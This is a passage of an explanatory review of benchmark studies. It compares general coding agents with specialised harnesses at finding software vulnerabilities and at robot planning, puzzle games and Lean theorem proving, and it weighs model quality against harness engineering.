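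Fort then ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings survived the filter. He sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 or 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real bugs, and FreeBSD's developers had confirmed some of them by the time he published. So a weak model found new flaws in an important codebase without being told where to look, although people and stronger tools made the final selection. Fort reported that the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found with its full system. He did not report that it found the OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic had found.

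The same scanner produced less clear results in *System Over Model, Tested*, where the independent researcher clearbluejar ran it on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models small enough for a home computer. Neither run reported the showcase flaw. Gemma 4 31B hallucinated a safety check that wasn't in the code. GPT-OSS-20b described the flaw correctly in one of three review rounds but gave an uncertain verdict in the other two, so the pipeline dropped it.

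Reruns gave different results. Gemma caught the flaw in 17 of 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding passed 11 of 14 further reviews. But clearbluejar knew which file to scan again. Someone searching for an unknown flaw would have to repeat the entire search and read many more false reports. Of the 30 flaws Gemma reported in its original run, only one was a real defect, and it was not the showcase flaw.

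An extra stage, in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, cut the 30 findings to five. When clearbluejar separately gave this stage the showcase flaw, it kept the flaw in all five trials. This is good evidence that a better harness can remove a small model's false alarms, though clearbluejar teaches a course on building such pipelines and so has a reason to emphasise the harness.

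### General agents with public models

*We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes how Vidoc Security, another company that sells AI security tools, tried to reproduce the findings by running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-source agent OpenCode. Each run began with the file that contained the bug. The model split the file into parts, and a separate agent examined each part, with access to the rest of the codebase.

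Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in the encryption library Botan in all three attempts. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models only partly identified two more flaws, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Vidoc did not test exploitation.

Dividing the file may have mattered a great deal. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the same two models, among others, on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. It gave each model either the whole file or only the relevant function, with a simple request to find the vulnerability. The table counts the runs in which a model's main finding was the showcase flaw, even if its explanation was incomplete.

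| What the model examined | Opus 4.6, FreeBSD | GPT-5.4, FreeBSD | Opus 4.6, OpenBSD | GPT-5.4, OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| File in parts, chosen by the model (Vidoc) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Relevant function only (Semgrep) | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Opus 4.6 succeeded in none of eight runs on OpenBSD with the first method and in all three with the second. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce such a split less than 1% of the time. However, the studies also used different prompts and scoring rules, which could have contributed to the difference. The result still suggests that Opus 4.6 could recognise this flaw and mainly needed a procedure that made it look at every part of the file. That procedure contains hardly any security expertise, and the model divided the file itself.

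Vidoc also gives no count of false reports. Its method divided the FreeBSD file into 42 parts, so 42 agents each had a chance to make one. Semgrep sells a code scanner, so it also benefits from its conclusion that conventional tools should select the code before a model examines it.

Academic researchers found the task harder. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested three models on six flaws that Anthropic had linked to Mythos, giving each model the right file and three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Opus 4, from May 2025, so the result is weak evidence about Anthropic's 2026 models. The agents usually settled on other suspicious code in the same file. Unlike Anthropic's agents, they could read the code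 but not run the program, so they couldn't test their guesses.

None of the models found the OpenBSD flaw, but a few failures don't prove that a model can't find it. If a model fails eight times out of eight, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would find the flaw at least once in 30 attempts about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Anthropic made about a thousand attempts across OpenBSD, but it doesn't report Mythos's success rate when it starts from the right file. Without that rate, nobody can tell how much of the OpenBSD result came from a better model and how much from repeated attempts. David and Gervais conclude that the public evidence doesn't yet separate the model's contribution from those of the harness and the search budget.

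### A clear gain in exploits, an unclear one in discovery

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by Epoch AI, assessed the two skills separately. Epoch AI, a research group, had tested Mythos for Anthropic before the model's release. For exploitation, the review combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index and compared each new model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

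There was no comparable benchmark for discovery, so Epoch AI counted the flaws that 21 organisations had disclosed. In May 2026 the number of serious flaws was 262% above the 2025 level. The rise coincided with the arrival of Mythos, but also with a large increase in spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws. Older models with the same budget might have found many of them.

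A Mythos scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, gave a similar result. The scan listed five issues as confirmed, but curl's developers accepted only one as a vulnerability, and a minor one. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had. Epoch AI inferred that those tools had already found whatever Mythos would have found. It thought the model's advantage in discovery was mainly that it produced fewer false reports and rated severity more accurately, which would still save reviewers a lot of time.

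Curl is unusual because so many people and tools had already examined it. Firefox, a much larger program, gave the opposite result. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026 and credited 271 of them to Mythos. The essay also cites XBOW, the security company behind the web challenges described earlier. XBOW had early access to Mythos and found it substantially better than previous models at spotting possible flaws, especially when source code was available. Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, relied on AISLE's research when he dismissed Mythos as hype, and the essay notes that he is an adviser to AISLE.

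AISLE's Fort later made a stronger claim in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, arguing that the company's system matches Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, though not at writing exploits. He counted three public credits each for AISLE and Anthropic in FreeBSD, and five for AISLE against one for Anthropic in an April release of the encryption library OpenSSL. He also reported that curl had twelve more confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, which undermines the idea that the Mythos scan found so little because almost nothing was left to find.

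These credits are independent evidence that an expert-built system can find important flaws without Mythos, but they are poor evidence that it is as good as Mythos. Nobody knows how much effort each company spent on each program, most of Anthropic's findings weren't yet public, and Fort chose which programs and releases to count. In this comparison, a simple harness with a stronger model and an elaborate harness with weaker models both found flaws.

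### Results with newer models

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, October 2026) is the best direct test of how models and harnesses combine. Galea Curmi and Wilde, who work at the investment firm Georgian, searched the code of a real web service whose flaws weren't public, so the models couldn't have memorised them. The harness was DeepSec, an open-source security scanner that selects suspicious files by pattern matching, sends an agent to investigate them, and then has the same model check its own findings.

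Four of the models ran with two versions of the investigation stage. One used a minimal prompt that asked for vulnerabilities. The other used a detailed security prompt and an automatically generated map of how the functions connect. The table shows the number of confirmed security flaws, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt and map | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0% |
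| Composer 2.5 | 72.5 | 87.0 | +20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 42.0 | +38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.0 | 25.5 | +96% |

Weaker models gained more in percentage terms. Composer 2.5 caught up with GPT-5.5, a much more expensive model. Gemma nearly doubled its score but still found less than a third as many flaws as GPT-5.5 did with the minimal prompt. A better harness could therefore make up for a small difference between models but not a large one. But even the minimal version kept DeepSec's file selection and checking stages, so the test doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would do as a plain agent.

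It is less clear which part of the engineering helped. The detailed prompt did better without the map than with it for every model except Gemma, and GLM-5.1 found 71.5 flaws using the prompt alone. But those GLM-5.1 runs cost about three times as much as its runs with the map, so the model may simply have done more work. Scores could also shift by as much as a third between identical runs.

Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran 24 combinations of models and general agents inside DeepSec with the detailed prompt. The average yield ranged from 11.5 to 121 flaws, so the choice of model clearly mattered. The most expensive models didn't find the most flaws. GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, found 121, compared with 95 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 76.5 for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower rate of false reports, at 6% against 15% for GLM-5.3. No combination found more than 60% of the 265 flaws found by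 all 24 together, so a team that ran several cheap models would have caught flaws that any single model missed.

Small models appear to do worst on the kind of code where Anthropic found its showcase flaws. AISLE's benchmark *HoF-Bench* (2026) contains 95 flaws that the company's own system found. A minimal scanner using small models found up to 65 of these flaws when it was given the right files. The flaws that every model missed were mostly in low-level infrastructure written in C. Because the benchmark is limited to what AISLE's system found, it can't include flaws that only a stronger model would catch.

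Newer general-purpose models also find more of at least one kind of flaw than Mythos does. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* compares models on finding a common class of access-control flaw in web applications. Mythos found 13.9% of the flaws, and 80% of its reports were correct. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%, with 76.5% of its reports correct, and GPT-5.6 Luna found 34.5%, with 78.8% correct. Mythos's large lead in exploiting memory errors evidently didn't carry over to finding access-control flaws.

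## Why do security teams still build specialised harnesses?

Cloudflare had early access to Mythos Preview and used it to search more than fifty of its own code repositories for security flaws. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Cloudflare built an eight-stage harness instead of using a general coding agent because a single agent covered too little of the code. Much of what the harness adds is organisation that any large search would need. Security-specific engineering can also find more flaws, but often at a higher cost per flaw, and in some tests that kept the model the same it found fewer.

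### Why one agent was not enough

When Cloudflare began using AI to look for vulnerabilities in 2025, its staff pointed a general coding agent at a repository and asked it to find them. The agent produced findings but left most of the code unexamined. Cloudflare attributes this to the way coding agents work. An agent fixing a bug reads a lot of code, forms one hypothesis and pursues it, whereas a security researcher thoroughly investigates one feature for one kind of attack, then repeats the process for thousands of other combinations.

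Cloudflare estimates that one coding-agent session on a 100,000-line repository usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of it before the context window fills up. The harness then compacts the history and may discard earlier findings that mattered. Cloudflare's other objection is speed, because a single agent tests one idea at a time and a large codebase needs many tested at once. Cloudflare still considers a coding agent good for a researcher who already has a lead and wants a second opinion.

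A tenth of a percent of 100,000 lines is 100 lines, so full coverage would take about a thousand sessions even if no two overlapped. An agent can read far more than 100 lines in a session, so the estimate must refer to code that it investigates in depth. Cloudflare doesn't explain how it arrived at the estimate, which looks much too pessimistic for smaller programs. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code one run on each of 20 open-source web applications. With Claude Opus 5, it found 85 of the 108 known flaws.

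A general agent can also start sub-agents, but these only partly answer both objections. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) accepts that sub-agents are a good starting point. But a company with many repositories needs hundreds of separate investigations, with results saved so that later runs can resume, merge and compare them, and a prompt can't provide that.

### Work management and security knowledge

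Cloudflare's harness typically runs about fifty "hunters" at once. Each hunter looks for one kind of attack in one part of the code, and can compile and run programs to test its guesses. A separate agent, which has a different prompt and cannot report new flaws itself, then tries to disprove each finding. Cloudflare found this far more effective than telling one agent to be careful. It also got better answers when it asked separately whether the code was faulty and whether an attacker could reach the fault.

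The table divides the work of each stage into what any large search would need and what takes knowledge of security.

| Stage | General work management | Security knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | An overview of the code and a first list of tasks | Where untrusted input enters and which parts of the system trust each other |
| Hunt | Many agents at once, each with a narrow task | Which kinds of attack to look for |
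| Validate | A second agent that tries to disprove each finding | Little |
| Gapfill | Another pass over areas that the hunters only skimmed | Little |
| Dedupe | One record for all findings with the same cause | Little |
| Trace | A search of the other repositories that use the faulty code | Whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw |
| Feedback | New tasks wherever a flaw turns out to be reachable | Little |
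| Report | A fixed format that a database can store | Little |

Five of the eight stages would look much the same in a search for errors in thousands of contracts. Anthropic's simpler set-up gave each agent its own file, which dealt with the coverage problem in a similar way with almost no security engineering.

Most of the security knowledge in Cloudflare's harness is in the prompts. The harness began as a security-audit skill of about 450 lines, which staff adjusted until it found real bugs. The company says the real value is still in the prompts, which keep the skill's attack scenarios, bug types and warning signs nearly unchanged. That is difficult to reconcile with its argument that the hard part is coordinating the agents. The prompts and the coordination may both be necessary, but Cloudflare reports no test of one without the other. It also doesn't say how many flaws a plain agent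 and the full harness each found in the same code. Its account is useful evidence of what a large company found practical, but it doesn't show how much the engineering helped.

### Claude Code against two specialised systems

*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the National University of Singapore, provides the kind of comparison that Cloudflare's account lacks. It starts from a weakness of general agents. An agent can run the program to check a flaw it suspects, but when it decides that a piece of code is safe, it moves on and nothing tests that decision.

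Code-Augur's example comes from Little CMS, a colour management library. One function seems to check that an image's pixel format has as many colour channels as its colour space, so an agent reading it is likely to conclude that the code is safe. Code-Augur has the agent write its assumption that the two numbers match into the program as an assertion, which raises an alarm if they ever differ. A fuzzer then searches for an input that makes them differ. One exists because the function accepts any format marked with a wildcard. A crafted file can therefore declare 13 channels where the library expects one, and a later step reads past the end of a four-byte buffer. If a broken assertion turns out to be harmless, the agent corrects its understanding of the code and tries again.

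Luo and colleagues compared Code-Augur with Claude Code and with Atlantis, the AIxCC winner, on 36 audits. Of these, 23 were based on AIxCC challenges and 13 on recently disclosed flaws in other programs. Each system had up to four hours and $100 of model fees per audit, and a finding counted only if it came with an input that reproduced the flaw. The table shows the results when all three systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

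| System | Known flaws found | Additional flaws found | Average cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Augur | 41 of 63 | 76 | $45.41 |
| Claude Code | 42 of 63 | 38 | $16.04 |
| Atlantis | 34 of 61 | 31 | $73.90 |

Code-Augur and Claude Code found equally many of the flaws on the benchmark's list, but Code-Augur found twice as many that weren't on it. In total, Code-Augur found about 1.5 times as many flaws for 2.8 times the money, so each flaw cost nearly twice as much. Claude Code might have closed part of the gap if it had been run repeatedly on the same budget, but Luo and colleagues didn't test this.

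The count of additional flaws also depends heavily on two programs. Code-Augur found 37 of its 76 in four versions of gpsd, a program that handles GPS receivers, where Claude Code found none. Some of these may be the same flaw in more than one version. Claude Code found 24 of its 38 in assimp, a library for 3D models, where Code-Augur found four. Counting the audits in which each system found additional flaws reduces the effect of these clusters. With the results from both models in the study combined, Code-Augur found additional flaws in 28 of the 36 audits, compared with 14 for Claude Code and eight for Atlantis. Code-Augur's advantage therefore seems real, although Luo and colleagues built Code-Augur themselves.

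Assertions account for much of Code-Augur's result. Of the 117 flaws it found with Sonnet 4.6, 45 were found when the fuzzer broke an assertion, 18 by fuzzing alone, and 54 by reading the code, as a general agent would. Testing assertions with a fuzzer is specialised engineering because it gives the agent a way to discover its own mistakes that it wouldn't otherwise have used.

Atlantis did worse than Claude Code and cost more than four times as much. On the programs that both could run, Claude Code found 42 of 61 known flaws and Atlantis found 34. This test compares a general agent with a complete cyber reasoning system on the same model, which the AIxCC patching studies did not do, but it covers only the discovery of flaws. It probably understates Atlantis's ability, because Atlantis relies on heavy fuzzing and had only 12 processor cores for four hours per audit, far less computing than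 in the AIxCC final. Claude Code ran with a prompt for finding bugs, so it was not quite a plain general agent.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes an even larger harness, MDASH, which coordinates more than 100 specialised agents across several models. Microsoft says that its security experts created and tuned the agents. It reports that MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a private test without a false alarm. MDASH also scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real flaws, about five points ahead of the next entry. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* reports a score of 96% at half the cost after Microsoft added its own security model, though this score counts any crash and may be more lenient. None of these figures shows how the same models would do without the agents, so the lead on CyberGym could come from the models as easily as from the agents.

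### Security harnesses from OpenAI and Anthropic

A company can also look for flaws before they enter a program by reviewing each change to the code. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 265 real changes that had each introduced a flaw into a widely used program such as Firefox or OpenSSL. They gave an agent the change and the full code, but no hint about the flaw. A judge model gave credit only if the agent explained the actual cause, so pointing at the right line for the wrong reason didn't count.

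Yang and colleagues ran each of two models in a general harness and in a security harness from that model's developer. Recall is the share of the flaws the agent found.

| Model | Harness | Recall | Findings per change | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 55.8% | 1.7 | $0.74 (mean) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex Security | 47.5% | 1.2 | $3.74 (mean) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 73.8% | 2.5 | $0.35 (median) |
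| Claude Opus 5.5 | Defending Code | 81.5% | 8.4 | $3.65 (median) |

The Opus rows cover the 260 changes that Anthropic's Defending Code harness completed. Counting the other five as misses would lower its recall to 80.0%.

Codex Security, OpenAI's security harness, missed 31 flaws that the general harness found, and it reported nothing at all on 21 of those changes. It found nine that the general harness missed. Yang and colleagues ran Codex Security without sub-agents and told it not to run long builds or tests, so it might have done better with other settings.

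Anthropic's harness found 31 flaws that Claude Code missed, and missed 11 that Claude Code found. It found all ten concurrency flaws, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other, while no model in a general harness found more than six. But it also produced more than three times as many findings, and in some of its most impressive successes, the correct finding was one of 14 to 32. A developer who read only the first finding would probably have done no better than with Claude Code, since that finding was right in at most 54.6% of cases with either harness. The benchmark doesn't measure how many of the extra findings were false.

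So the two harnesses changed recall partly by changing how readily the model reports a possible flaw. A user might get some of the same effect by asking a general agent to report more, or by running it several times, at roughly a tenth of the price per run. A newer model helped more than either security harness. GPT-6 Sol in the ordinary Codex CLI found 76.2% of the flaws, 20 percentage points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost slightly less per change.

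Tal and colleagues traced a similar loss to a specific set of instructions. Claude Code's built-in security-review command tells the model not to report one class of flaw, in which a slow text-matching pattern can freeze a program, and to report two other classes only if it is extremely confident. Someone presumably wrote those instructions to spare developers false alarms. When Tal and colleagues ran Opus 5 again with a general audit prompt instead, it found 16 of the 20 flaws in those three classes, up from 9, and 71 of the 78 flaws in other classes, up from 69. They ran each version only once, about a month apart, but most of the gain was in the classes that the instructions had discouraged the model from reporting.

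### Written instructions for the Linux kernel

The easiest way to specialise an agent is to give it a file of instructions, called a skill. In *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026) tested 37 publicly available security skills on 100 recent flaws in the Linux kernel. They ran every skill in Claude Code with four models, for a total of 14,800 runs. Although the agent was told which files to inspect, only 11.1% of runs identified the correct function, statement and type of flaw. Rates for individual skills ranged from 3% to 15.75%.

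The better skills tended to search broadly for suspicious code and then check each suspicion in a separate step. The weaker ones often started from a fixed list of patterns and missed flaws outside it. The type of flaw mattered even more. Runs were fully correct for 40% of out-of-bounds memory writes, where the evidence usually lies close together, but for fewer than 5% of flaws involving faulty locking between parallel processes.

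Xue and colleagues then refined five of the strongest skills. In each round, a model studied the failed runs, identified which steps the instructions lacked and rewrote the instructions. The researchers then tested the original and refined versions on 100 new flaws with the same four models. Across 2,000 runs for each version, fully correct answers rose from 121 (6.05%) to 224 (11.20%). The paper's advertised eightfold improvement comes from a single skill with a single model, which went from 2% to 16%.

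The gain depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 8.6% to 18.4%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 3.4% to 4.4%. Galea Curmi and Wilde found the reverse on a web service, where detailed prompts and a map of the code helped weaker models most. The results probably differ because a weak model can benefit from being shown where to look but struggles to carry out a long and demanding procedure. In the kernel study, nearly all the failures that remained after refinement came from the agent's execution, not from gaps in the instructions.

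Xue and colleagues report no runs without a skill, so their result shows that better security instructions beat worse ones but doesn't show whether they beat having none. That missing comparison matters because added security guidance lowered Codex's average score on the web challenges. Still, the refined skills nearly doubled accuracy on flaws not used in the refinement process, which is good evidence that detailed procedural knowledge can help on hard code.

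### What specialised engineering is still good for

The clearest use of a specialised harness is coverage. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 in the same harness on three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false reports, 121 potential flaws remained. All three models found only one of them, two models found each of another 20, and a single model found each of the other 100.

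Some of that disagreement is due to chance, because a model finds different flaws each time it runs. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests, a single run found, on average, 68% to 91% of the confirmed flaws that the same model found in two runs combined. Repeating the search with several models and merging the results requires a system like Cloudflare's, but mostly the parts that manage the work.

Conventional security tools can add coverage too. Snyk Code, a commercial scanner that follows fixed rules, found 89 of the 108 flaws in Tal and colleagues' test and took only eight minutes to scan all 20 applications. Snyk Code and Opus 5 under the security-review command together found 101. But with the general audit prompt, Opus 5 found 93 flaws to the scanner's 87 on the 19 applications the model completed, and the scanner added only five that Opus 5 had missed. Tal and all the co-authors work for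 Snyk, which makes a result unfavourable to their own product more credible.

Human choices can also reduce coverage. DeepSec, the scanner that Galea Curmi and Wilde used, selects files for its model by pattern matching. In Tal and colleagues' test, this stage selected no relevant file for 52 of the 108 flaws. A better model would not have helped, because it would never have received the code.

Specialised engineering can also reduce false alarms. Cloudflare found that a model asked to look for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, usually with words such as "possibly" or "could in theory". Each report takes up someone's time. For GPT-5.5, Galea Curmi and Wilde's detailed prompt and map of the code didn't raise the number of confirmed flaws, but they cut the share of false or unresolved reports from 10.0% to 5.3%. For GLM-5.1, however, that share rose from 13.3% to 29.4%.

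Checking stages can also discard real flaws. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test of 24 combinations of models and agents, the models discarded about a tenth of the real flaws when checking their own findings (455 out of 4,434, counting each combination's flaws separately). Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a missed flaw costs compared with an hour of an engineer's time.

A specialised harness can save money by making a cheap model good enough. Code-Augur with DeepSeek V4 Pro found an average of 100 flaws across the 36 audits, at $2.19 per audit. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 found 80, at about seven times the price. Claude Code with DeepSeek cost only $0.30 per audit, but found 55. A company that scans its code every week could soon recover the cost of building the harness, but someone who needs a single audit would have little reason to build one.

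General agents have the least information to work with when a result can't be checked automatically. A crash proves that a program has a fault, but it doesn't show whether an outsider could trigger it in a company's live system. Cloudflare considers the tracing stage, which tries to answer that question, the most important of its harness's eight stages. When the harness confirms a flaw in a shared library, an agent searches each repository that uses the library for a path from an attacker's input to the flaw, using an index of how Cloudflare's repositories connect.

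The software company Elastic built a pipeline for a similar judgement. Its *Agents vs. agents* reports that outsiders hoping for a reward sent the company over 1,390 vulnerability reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. An engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to judge a typical one. The pipeline examines each report in eight stages and has a separate reviewer challenge the conclusions. This typically costs about $2 per report, and a person still makes the final decision.

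On 764 reports with known outcomes, the pipeline agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. But a program that rejected everything might also agree with them fairly often, because the engineers spend most of their time on reports that they end up closing. Elastic doesn't compare the pipeline with a plain agent. However, its staff adjusted the pipeline's rules against more than 3,300 past reports, which record what the company has accepted as a flaw in its products and what it has dismissed as intended behaviour. A general agent, however good its model, would not have that knowledge unless Elastic supplied it.

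## Does the pattern hold outside software and security?

General coding agents have also matched or beaten specialised systems at planning for simulated robots, proving theorems and producing scientific images. They have struggled with complicated business tasks and unfamiliar software. They tend to do well when they can act through code, test their results and find the knowledge they need in written sources. However, only some of the studies use the same model for both systems, and several of the specialised systems are research prototypes rather than the product of years of engineering.

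### Planning for robots

A robot that has to fetch a block from behind other blocks must decide which objects to move and in what order, and it must find arm movements that reach each object without hitting anything. Moving one block changes which movements are possible next, so the robot can't solve these two problems separately. Roboticists call the combined problem task and motion planning. Conventional planners search over both the order of steps and the movements. They rely on experts to specify what each action requires and does, and to write procedures that propose grips and positions.

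Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, tested Claude Code and Codex in 28 simulated environments. For each environment, the agent had to write a program that could control the robot in any problem from that environment, whatever the number of objects. The agent received a description of the task and access to a simulator, where it could start new problems and try out actions. It had a basic Python installation, a $20 budget and no internet access. Merler and colleagues then froze the program and ran it on 100 new problems without a language model. They repeated the whole process five times for each environment.

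Hand-engineered planners were available for 16 of the environments.

| System | Average success | Environments where it beat the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered planner | 47% | – |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 9 of 16 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 82% | 12 of 16 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 15 of 16 |

The agents' programs were also much faster. Where the number of objects varied, the planners took an average of 29 seconds per problem, compared with 2.1 seconds for the Opus programs and 0.5 for the Astra programs. A planner works out each problem from scratch, whereas the agents had done most of the work in advance. The planners' slowness may explain some of their failures, because every system had only 60 seconds per problem.

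The agents did the specialised engineering themselves here, and each wrote a specialised program. In one environment, Opus 5 wrote a mathematical model of the robot's arm from memory. The simulator didn't report the position of the robot's hand, so the agent had the robot hold a cube and used the cube's position instead. It then adjusted six numbers in its model, which cut the average error from 38.9 mm to 1.8 mm. A robotics engineer would normally do this sort of calibration.

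With the same Codex harness, Astra's result was 39 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, a gap more than four times Sol's lead over the planner. Testing only Sol would have suggested that coding agents are slightly better than planners, while testing only Astra would have suggested that the problems are nearly solved. Sol ran at medium reasoning effort and Astra at high, so the gap doesn't come entirely from the model. Still, a conclusion about general agents in a field like this can become outdated with the next model.

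Astra had a higher average than Opus 5 in 20 of the 28 environments, partly because it was more consistent. In 11 of those 20, the best of the five Opus programs was at least as good as the best Astra program, so a user with a simulator could run Opus several times, test the programs and keep the best one.

Merler and colleagues also ran Opus 5 in LLMGenPlan, a fixed pipeline that tested each program the model wrote and returned a standard error report. The pipeline averaged 28% over all 28 environments, even though its prompt included the simulator's source code. Claude Code averaged 84% with the source code and the same budget, and 74% without the code. The pipeline ran Opus 5 without extended thinking, which probably widened the gap. But Claude Code could also write its own tests, and in the logs, it used them to find unusual cases and correct its programs.

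These results come from simulations that gave the program the exact position of every object. A real robot has to work from cameras and other sensors, so the study provides little evidence about physical skill.

### One harness for many kinds of task

Other researchers have kept the harness unchanged and varied the task. Bandel and colleagues built a framework called Exgentic to run five general harnesses with five models on six established benchmarks, which cover coding, customer service, technical support, personal assistance and research. Nobody tuned the harnesses to the benchmarks. The project's blog post, *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, reports that the choice of model affected the results most. Two models with public weights trailed the leading closed models by 18 to 29 points on average. With Claude Opus 4.5, four of the harnesses scored between 62% and 73%, so the harness still mattered.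 Adding a step that selected the relevant tools for each task improved every model's results.

The post also reports that general agents matched or beat the best specialised systems on most of the benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the post compares the best general result on each benchmark with the top entry on that benchmark's leaderboard. The best general result could come from a different agent each time, and the specialised entries may have used older models.

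*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) makes a more careful comparison. Rodionov ran one specialised harness with successively stronger models, which nobody had done on the web-security challenges. The test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score rewards completing levels in few actions, compared with human play. Rodionov also ran a general harness, built on Codex, and used it unchanged on ARC-AGI-3, on a set of mazes and on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench.

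| Model and reasoning effort | General harness | Specialised harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 53.2% | 25.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 71.1% | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 92.2% | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 97.9% | 8.3 |

The specialised harness's lead over the general harness fell from about 26 points to 8 as the model improved, but the scores were also approaching 100%. The specialised harness removed a larger share of the remaining failures as the model improved, rising from 35% in the weakest set-up to 79% in the strongest, where the general harness was 10.4 points short of a perfect score. Some of the lead may come from extra computation, because the specialised harness used nearly seven times as many price-weighted tokens as the general harness in the weakest set-up and 1.7 times as many in the strongest.

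The specialised harness sorted the agent's records by level and attempt, required the agent to keep a written account of how the game worked, and had a script restart the game after a loss. It contained no additional rules or solutions for the games. The general agent had the tools to do all three things, and its instructions explained when to restart. But when Rodionov moved only the restart decision to a script in an improved version of the general harness, the change closed 34% to 60% of the remaining gap.

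That improved version differed from the original in one instruction. The original told the agent to keep working until it had finished, and the new one told it to stop and report whenever it was unsure how to proceed. A script replied to these reports, but it only reminded the agent of its goal and told it to continue. The new instruction raised the ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points and helped in seven of eight comparisons on the mazes, but it had little consistent effect on Terminal-Bench. It also increased token use on both ARC-AGI-3 and the mazes. Rodionov had developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3 but not on the mazes, so the maze results are better evidence that the improvement is general.

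### Mathematics and science

In formal mathematics, the proof checker Lean verifies every step of a proof. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) collects 341 theorems from advanced textbooks and course notes. Mathematicians translated the statements into Lean, and agents had to write the proofs, often after building definitions and smaller results that Lean's library lacked.

Claude Opus 5 proved 218 of the theorems when run in Claude Code and 211 when run in a simple loop that the researchers had written for the benchmark. It proved 20 theorems only in Claude Code and 13 only in the simple loop, a difference that would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the two harnesses were equally good. Switching the model in the simple loop to GPT-6 Astra raised the total from 211 to 281, ten times the gain from switching to Claude Code. Both harnesses had the same Lean tools, and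 neither contained an expert's strategy for finding proofs, so the result mostly compares one general harness with another.

Expert additions to a general-purpose harness may still help. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) compared systems that use Lean to prove that programs meet their specifications. On one set of 183 problems, Claude Code with some added Lean instructions and tools solved 136, and the specialised prover Aristotle solved 132. Numina-Lean-Agent, which gives Claude Code mathematical search and a second model to consult, solved 159. The systems didn't all use the same model, so the gains can't be credited to the harness alone.

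Results on reproducing scientific papers depend heavily on the model and the quality of the benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, Kapoor and colleagues' task-specific harness, CORE-Agent, usually beat their all-purpose agent, but Claude Code later outscored both. The leaderboard's pages for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code* show that Opus 4.5 scored 33% in the all-purpose agent, 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code.

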